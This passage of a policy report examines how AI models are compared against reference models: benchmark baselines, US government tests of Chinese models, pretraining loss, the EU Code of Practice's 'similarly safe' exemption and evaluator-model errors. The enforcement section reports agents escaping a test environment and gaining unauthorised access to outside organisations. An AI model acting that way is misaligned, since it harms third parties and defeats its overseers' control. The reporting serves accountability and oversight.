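The revision also introduced a statistical model that can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so Epoch changes them to 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It might do so because, under the formula, an expected score of 99.99 per cent on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope implies a capability about 11 points higher than an expected score of 99.9 per cent. Results on harder benchmarks should limit the effect,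 but it is still a reason to retire tests on which the best models get nearly perfect scores.

### Win rates and the choice of baseline

Some rankings score a model by comparing its answers with those of a fixed baseline model instead of checking them against right answers. For each question, an evaluator model picks the better of the two answers. The tested model's score is its win rate, the share of questions on which the evaluator picks its answer. AlpacaEval, a well-known test of how well chatbots follow instructions, works this way, and its second version uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

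This saves a lot of work. Comparing 20 models with one another takes 190 pairings, but comparing 19 of them with the twentieth takes only 19. The shortcut assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. They may not be, even if the evaluator is perfectly consistent. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of question, and three models have different strengths:

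| Questions | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Letter writing | B | C | A |
| Programming | C | A | B |

A beats B on mathematics and programming, B beats C on mathematics and letters, and C beats A on letters and programming. Each wins two-thirds of the time against one rival and one-third against the other. The ranking then depends entirely on the baseline:

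| Baseline | Win rates of the others | Ranking, with the baseline at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 67%, B 33% | C, A, B |
| B | A 67%, C 33% | A, B, C |
| C | B 67%, A 33% | B, C, A |

Whoever picks the baseline in this example also picks the winner.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. They found that evaluator models do have non-transitive preferences and that rankings change with the baseline. To address this, they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. This raised one measure of agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent, and another from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent. The improvement is modest, so a single baseline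 usually gets the broad order right. It is least reliable for models that are close in strength, which are often the ones a buyer or regulator most needs to rank.

AILuminate's ratio and the ECI's anchors can't cause this problem. Each system has its own score before the comparison, and dividing all the scores by the same number, or rescaling them in the same way, doesn't change their order. A different reference can change a chatbot's grade, but it can't put a chatbot with more violations ahead of one with fewer.

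### US government comparisons with Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests Chinese models against American "reference models". It chooses these separately for each report, and the choice affects its findings.

According to NIST, CAISI's first such study, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates". But the American models were strong ones selected from two companies. Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, pointed out that the study did not include Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that others had found to generate misinformation. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, which came out the same week as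 the study.

*US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, from Digital Watch, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American reference models. Comparison with other American models could have given a different multiple. The multiple is also hard to interpret without the reference models' own rate, because four times 1 per cent is a very different result from four times 20 per cent.

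The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's grade depends on the comparator. CAISI placed the models on an Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, where a 200-point gap means that the higher-scoring model has about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800.

| American model | Score | DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a task, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
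| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | Less than a tenth |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | About a third |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | About a third higher |

CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI has the stronger case because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less chance to train for them. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tailor their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

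For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. From this comparison with a single American model, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability. The filter also used the price per token, although the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model needs. An American model that charged much more per token but used very few tokens might have been cheaper than both, but the filter would have excluded it.

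A lag measured in months depends on which capabilities are compared as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities but the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. The lag also depends on which American models count as the frontier. On a test of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.

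CAISI set up the reference models differently for different parts of that report. It measured capabilities with the American companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. It tested safeguards on the public versions, with that layer on. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai might apply to its paid service. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. This is a fair comparison for someone worried about misuse, because anyone can run the weights without filters. It is a less reliable guide for a company deciding whether to buy Z.ai's service, and CAISI warns that tests through the service might give different results.

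### OpenAI, Anthropic and pretraining loss

Late in 2026, the two largest American AI developers published figures that look comparable but lack a common reference. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

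Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100 per cent would have a loss of zero.

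According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a recent model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same part of its own code, which it had kept out of training, so the figures are comparable.

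Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the exchange of data but saw several drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Anthropic had measured its loss on its own code, so readers can't tell from the two curves which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

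The data matter because some code is easier to predict. A company whose programmers follow strict conventions and repeat standard passages will get a lower loss from the same model. The units matter because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If the first company's software splits the file into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, the first company will report a loss of 0.8 per token and the second will report 1.0.

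Different units also distort the slopes, so in this example equal progress would look 25 per cent faster at the second company. A sudden bend would still show up in either company's curve, so outsiders can compare when progress sped up more reliably than they can compare the rate of progress.

The companies could solve the problem by testing their models on the same secret text, held by a third party, and reporting the loss per character. With a reference model, they could instead test on their own code and keep it private. Each company would run the same open-weight model on its code and publish that model's loss next to the loss of its own model. Suppose OpenAI's model had a loss of 0.80 per character where the reference had 1.00, and Anthropic's had 0.90 where the reference had 1.20. Anthropic's model would do better by this measure, with a loss 25 per cent below the reference's compared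 with 20 per cent for OpenAI's, even though its raw loss is higher. This would be a rough correction, since the reference might be better at one company's programming languages than the other's.

Even a perfectly comparable loss would be an incomplete measure of what models can do, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan's examples, listed by a Japanese news site in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 12 points lower.

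Those index scores also need care, because two versions of an index can share an anchor and still have different scales if they use different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes how Anthropic calculates its version from its own mix of public and internal benchmarks. Anthropic and Epoch AI both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, but Anthropic's version puts o3 at 149, while Epoch AI has put it at 147.

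In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar for loss measured on code, web pages or other text. If it also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most.

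## The EU rule that compares a new model with a safe reference model

The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way for providers of the most advanced AI models to meet their duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter requires less of this work, including testing, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. Outside testers then don't have to spend weeks on a small, cheap model that has no dangerous capabilities beyond its predecessor's.

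The comparison covers one risk at a time. Every company that signs the Code has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model might be similarly safe to the reference model on harmful manipulation but still need full testing for cyberattacks.

### What makes a model a safe reference

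The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces sets three conditions for a safe reference model. One is that the model either was on the market before the chapter's publication or has been through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, its risks must have been found acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, must have received a report on it. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one by running tests and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the provider adds safeguards and starts again.

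The route for older models requires none of this. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time, and any of them could become a reference because of its age if it met the other conditions. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. So a newer model can be exempt from testing on the basis of a reference model that doesn't yet have to comply. This matters less as models improve, because o3 can't be the reference for a new model that clearly outperforms it.

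The provider must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for every model the provider developed itself. For anyone else's model, it does so only if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Google could therefore use an earlier Gemini almost automatically but would struggle to use Claude. A new company with no earlier models would probably need an open-weight reference, and even the weights might not be enough, because they don't show how the developer trained the model or what safeguards are used with it.

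This condition makes sense as a safety rule, because nobody can responsibly vouch for a model they barely know. But it favours established companies, which have earlier models to choose from.

Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. This applies to older models too. If an incident showed that o3 could help someone carry out a serious attack, o3 would no longer qualify as a safe reference model, regardless of its release date.

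Each provider picks its own reference models, so ten providers covering the four risks could use 40 different ones, which might not be comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues more broadly that companies still partly define compliance by their own criteria, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

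### Showing that a new model is no riskier

Once the provider has a reference model, it has to show three things about the new model. One is that the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could turn into harm. Suppose the reference model only answers questions about computer security, while the new model can also operate a computer for hours on its own. The new model creates a new scenario for cyberattacks even if it has no more knowledge of computer security than the reference model.

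The new model must also score no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The provider may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in risk. The Code gives no figure for "negligible", "minor" or "material".

Lastly, the provider must not know of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, or have any other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown. This condition covers dangers that benchmarks miss, so a new model with identical scores would fail if it was more likely to deceive its users or if its filters were easier to bypass.

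A separate paragraph requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model, so a provider can't simply accept equal benchmark scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 independent tasks, a score of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about four. If both models score 40 per cent, the new model could still be a few points better than the reference. A cautious provider would want the new model to score about 36 per cent or less, or would use a much larger benchmark.

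### Which duties fall away

| Usual duty | Effect of similarly safe status |
|---|---|
| Independent outside experts evaluate the model before release | Not required for that risk |
| After release, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| The provider updates its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
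| The provider publishes a summary of its report on the model, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| The provider publishes a summary of its overall safety framework, where this is needed | Not required if all its models have the status |

Each six-monthly update must be based on a new full assessment, so a model that qualifies for every risk avoids both the repeated assessments and the paperwork.

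The provider still has to identify the risks, run the comparison benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable, maintain safeguards, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a report explaining how both the reference model and the new model meet the conditions.

The Code is less clear about whether the provider may cut back its own tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer that allows "lighter-touch evaluations" for a similarly safe model. The Code's reference to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment supports that reading, but the Code expressly waives only the outside evaluation. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the Code. The example is stricter than the Code in one respect, because it also requires the developer to look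 for risky differences in architecture and in how it makes the model available.

The best argument for the exemption is that outside evaluators are scarce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's unit for these models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. Evaluators' time is better spent on a model with new abilities than on a slimmed-down version of an old one. But the same shortage makes it harder for the AI Office to catch a company that has wrongly judged its model to be similar, and the exemption removes the outsiders most likely to notice the mistake.

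### When a reference loses its status

A reference model may lose its status if, for example, new evidence suggests its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the parts of the assessment that the provider skipped.

The provider has six months to replace the missing evidence, but the rest of the Code still applies during that time. This matters because six months is a long time if the dependent model shares the reference's fault. The Code gives a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", a term that includes safe references, as one example of a reason to update a model's report. If the provider concludes that the dependent model's own risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model or take other measures to make the risks acceptable, even if the six months haven't ended.

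### Can an excused model become a reference?

A company might show that model B is similar to model A, skip the outside evaluation of B, and then want to use B as the reference for model C, C for D, and so on. Appendix 2 doesn't directly say whether this is allowed.

The wording suggests that B can't become a reference model itself. A model released after the chapter's publication becomes a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. When B's reference loses its status, the provider must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's full assessment, which implies that B hadn't completed it before.

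A company could reasonably argue the opposite. The Code requires a full assessment before any model goes on the market, with no general exception for similarly safe models. The waiver of outside evaluation is in the rules for carrying out that assessment. A company that did everything the rules required for B could therefore say it had completed the process.

That argument leaves the phrase about exempted parts with little meaning. It also fits poorly with the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the Code, interprets the Code by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and the purpose. All three count against chains, but no published guidance appears to settle the question.

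Comparing each new model with the one before it would allow the "boiling frog" dynamic that Ziosi and her colleagues describe, in which small increases in risk add up. The table assumes that a provider treats a certain percentage increase in risk as too small to matter. It compares ten new models that all use the original reference with ten that each use the previous model as their reference.

| Increase allowed each time | Highest risk if all ten use the original | Risk of the tenth model in a chain |
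|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% above the original | 10.5% above |
| 2% | 2% above | 21.9% above |
| 5% | 5% above | 62.9% above |

The same thing can happen with benchmark scores. If the original solves 120 of 300 hacking tasks and each successor solves three more, comparing each model with the one before it shows a rise of one percentage point. The tenth successor solves 150 tasks, or 50 per cent, up from the original's 40 per cent. A wide safety margin would help at each step, but only a comparison with the original, or a new full assessment, would reveal the total rise.

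Something similar could happen within a single model, even without chains of references. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines that count all of a provider's later work on the same large pretraining run as part of the same model. The Code lets a provider reuse the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A material change requires a new assessment before release, but ten updates could each be immaterial and still add up to a large change. Reassessing a company's most capable models every six months is a good protection against this, but similarly safe status can remove that duty.

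### Medical devices and section 510(k)

American regulators have for decades used a medical device rule that does permit chains of comparisons. When Congress created the modern system for regulating devices in 1976, it let existing ones stay on the market. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell many new devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no new kinds of safety question. If they differ, the company must also provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a device, later devices can use it as their predicate.

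The ASR XL, a hip implant from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, shows the harm that can result. Its metal ball rubbed against a metal cup, which could release particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British registry data, about one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

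Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL's predicates and those devices' own predicates. They found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had since largely abandoned. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. Its design combined features of several predecessors, so no single predecessor had shown how the combination would perform in patients.

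The Code allows a milder version of that last problem, because a provider may compare a new model with one reference for cyberattacks and another for loss of control. Suppose the cyberattack reference is good at finding software flaws but can't work alone for long, while the loss-of-control reference can work alone all day but is poor at hacking. A new model with both strengths might match each reference on the tests for that reference's risk and still be more dangerous than either. The Code's other tests should catch this, but only if the provider considers the abilities together.

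In 2011 the Institute of Medicine published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a review of the 510(k) process requested by the FDA. The report concluded that 510(k) clearance was not designed to determine whether a device is safe and effective, and that reform couldn't make it a reliable way to do so. If the original predicates were never properly assessed, showing that later devices resemble them doesn't show that those devices are safe and effective. The report recommended replacing the process for moderate-risk devices, but it did not conclude that devices already cleared were generally unsafe.

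The FDA kept the route but made several changes. Guidance from 2014 stopped companies from combining the intended use of one predicate with the technology of another that had a different use. In 2016 the agency required makers of metal-on-metal total hips to seek full approval, which depends on direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 it reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old and said it wanted companies to use newer ones. The next year it began letting makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their devices directly with a predicate. Draft guidance from 2023 encourages companies to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

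Supporters of the 510(k) route argue that most new devices are modest improvements on old ones, and that requiring a clinical trial for every new catheter or blood-pressure monitor would cost a great deal and delay useful changes. Ralph Hall, a law professor, found that more than 99 per cent of the 510(k) submissions he studied had not led to the FDA's most serious class of recall. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 510(k) devices accounted for 80 of 113 such recalls between 2005 and 2009. The findings are compatible because the 510(k) route handles far more devices than full approval does. Neither shows how many patients would have been harmed or helped under a different system.

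If the Code rules out chains of comparisons, it is stricter than section 510(k), because no model could then be more than one comparison away from a reference that was fully assessed or already on the market in July 2025. It is less strict about who decides, because an AI provider makes the judgement itself and explains it to the AI Office, whereas the FDA reviews a company's claim of equivalence before the device goes on sale. Both systems share a weakness, which is that older products can serve as comparators without having passed the test that new ones face. This should become less of a problem for AI as newer, fully assessed models replace the older ones. Medical predicates had no comparable expiry, and some chains lasted half a century.

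### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Appendix 2 allows less testing of a new model based on a comparison with an accepted model. Some companies also use comparison in their own frameworks, but they compare themselves with a less careful rival to justify weaker safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

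Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in version 2.2, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists as current in November 2025. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, makes comparison with competitors part of the policy's basic design. Time magazine reported that Anthropic promises in it to match or surpass rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

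Other frameworks make the comparison part of the risk assessment. Google DeepMind's takes rivals' weaker safeguards into account, as the opening section described. Under Meta's July 2025 framework, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that gives attackers the same help as one already on the market might not meet that test, however much help it gives.

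The argument for these clauses is sound. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out a certain attack, another company's refusal to answer the same question adds little safety. But a rival's model may be less capable, less reliable or available to fewer people, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overlook those differences. The clauses can also lead every company to weaken its safeguards towards the lowest level among them. If one developer blocks 80 per cent of dangerous requests and its competitors block 99 per cent, each competitor could drop to 81 per cent and still claim to be more protective than that developer.

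The Code has no general clause of this kind. A provider may study what other models on the market can do, but it may proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable. The exception is that a provider doesn't have to meet the Code's requirements for protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Thieves would gain little by stealing such a model. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption without becoming any safer.

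OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code and California's frontier AI law, does not include the Preparedness Framework's clause about rivals. One of its thresholds uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Competitors' later releases can't raise that baseline, but the comparison becomes harder to test each year because few people still work without newer tools.

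### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, and can use its formal powers if those prove insufficient. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, and people working with AI providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

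The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

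In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays more of the Euronews account, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office requested information from both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still listed the Commission's questions to both companies among the latest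 developments.

Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "external evaluation" among other issues. Appendix 2 can remove the duty to have external evaluation, but no public information connects the investigation to the appendix. The incidents could still affect later uses of the rule. If either company wanted to use one of the models involved as a safe reference for cyberattacks or loss of control, it would have to explain why the incident did not give reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks were unacceptable.

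No provider is publicly known to have used the rule. The nearest thing to evidence is a framework in which OpenAI reserves the right not to update a model's report every six months if the model is similarly safe or safer. The framework names no model to which this has applied. It also omits the Code's condition that the model must be similarly safe or safer for every identified risk, although the document is only a summary and the full version may include it.

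The lack of known cases is weak evidence that providers aren't using the exemption, because a provider that uses it no longer has to publish a summary of its report on the model. The AI Office is in a better position to know, since the unpublished report must identify and justify any use of the exemption. It could publish the number of times providers have claimed the exemption, and the reference model used in each case, without revealing their test results.

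## Evaluator models and how they could be certified

Comparing the safety of two models requires deciding which of their answers are unsafe. A benchmark can involve thousands of answers, too many for people to read every time a company releases a model, so testers usually use an evaluator model, often called a judge, to mark them.

The tester gives the evaluator a question, the answer from the system under test and the marking rules. In a typical safety test, the evaluator estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe, and the tester's software compares that with a threshold. An answer judged 30 per cent likely to be unsafe passes if the threshold is 50 per cent and fails if it is 20 per cent. In other tests, the evaluator gives a mark, say from one to five, or picks the better of two answers.

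An evaluator model that gets a rule wrong can repeat the mistake for every system it marks, whereas a human marker who misreads an answer gets one result wrong. If the evaluator treats any mention of a drug dose as dangerous, for example, chatbots that answer ordinary questions about paracetamol doses get worse scores, and their developers have a reason to make them refuse such questions.

### AILuminate's jury

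According to *AILuminate*, MLCommons uses several evaluator models as a jury, because a single off-the-shelf model might favour its own developer's chatbots. Some are open models that MLCommons trained further for this benchmark, and others are general-purpose models with specially written instructions. MLCommons considered safety filters such as LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and general models from the Llama and Mistral families. It keeps secret which models it chose and how it combines their verdicts.

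Fine-tuning is practical because MLCommons knows every prompt in advance, so its evaluators only have to recognise bad answers to those prompts. Two companies produced the training labels, using answers that several AI systems had given to the benchmark's practice prompts. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided the label. If each rater is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But voting can't correct a mistake that all three make, perhaps because the guidelines are unclear or the subject needs an expert. MLCommons lists clearer instructions for raters among the improvements it needs. It also had a Stanford psychiatry group look for bad answers about suicide and self-harm that ordinary raters might miss.

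MLCommons chose a combining rule that gives repeatable results and fits its preference for false alarms over missed violations. The table shows the trade-off for three hypothetical evaluators that each catch 90 per cent of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 3 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides alone | 90% | 3% |
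| At least two of three must agree | 97.2% | 0.3% |
| Any one of three is enough | 99.9% | 8.7% |

These figures assume that the evaluators make independent mistakes. Different models often share mistakes, so a real jury gains less from voting.

### What marking errors do to a grade

Two numbers describe an evaluator's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of answers that break the rules which it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. A single accuracy figure can mislead. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its answers, an evaluator that passes everything is right 99 per cent of the time but catches no violations.

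The violation rate that an evaluator reports is a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can rearrange this to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for evaluator models. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it over the usual practice of publishing the raw score.

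Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. A chatbot really breaks the rules in 4 per cent of its answers, and the reference model does so in 1 per cent.

Chatbot: 0.95 × 4% + 0.03 × 96% = 6.68%

Reference: 0.95 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.92%

The true ratio of 4 is "Poor" on AILuminate's scale, but the observed ratio of 1.7 is "Fair". The correction recovers the chatbot's true rate: (6.68% + 97% − 100%) ÷ 92% = 4%.

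*AILuminate* claims that comparison with a reference largely cancels such errors. The next table tests this claim using the same imaginary evaluator and reference.

| Chatbot's true rate | True ratio and grade | Observed rate | Observed ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, Excellent | 3.0% | 0.8, Good |
| 0.5% | 0.5, Very Good | 3.5% | 0.9, Good |
| 1% | 1, Good | 3.9% | 1, Good |
| 2% | 2, Fair | 4.8% | 1.2, Good |
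| 4% | 4, Poor | 6.7% | 1.7, Fair |
| 10% | 10, Poor | 12.2% | 3.1, Poor |

The claim is right for a chatbot about as safe as the reference, because both have observed rates almost four times their true rates and the grade is still correct. It is wrong for most other chatbots. A flawless one can't be graded above "Good", and a bad one has to break the rules about 9.5 times as often as the reference to be graded "Poor". A more accurate evaluator would distort the grades far less. With a specificity of 99.9 per cent, the chatbot with a true rate of 4 per cent would have a ratio of 3.7 and correctly be graded "Poor". But MLCommons' evaluators are prone to false alarms, so its grades probably understate the differences between chatbots.

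Subtracting the scores would work better than dividing them. The observed gap between the chatbot and the reference is 2.76 percentage points, close to the true gap of 3, because most of the false alarms cancel.

The correction formula is hard to apply because it requires a very precise measurement of specificity. Lee and colleagues calculate that in one example, about 200 human-labelled answers would narrow the range of uncertainty to ten percentage points, which is far too wide to tell a violation rate of 4 per cent from one of 1 per cent. By their formula, even if the benchmark had unlimited questions, checking the imaginary evaluator on 1,000 acceptable answers would leave a margin of about 1.1 points either way around a true rate of 1 per cent. Checking it on 10,000 would reduce the margin to about 0.4 points.

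### When errors differ between systems

Both the correction and MLCommons' argument are much less reliable if the evaluator makes different mistakes with different systems. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. Two evaluators, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

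In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the two evaluators' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. The best method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

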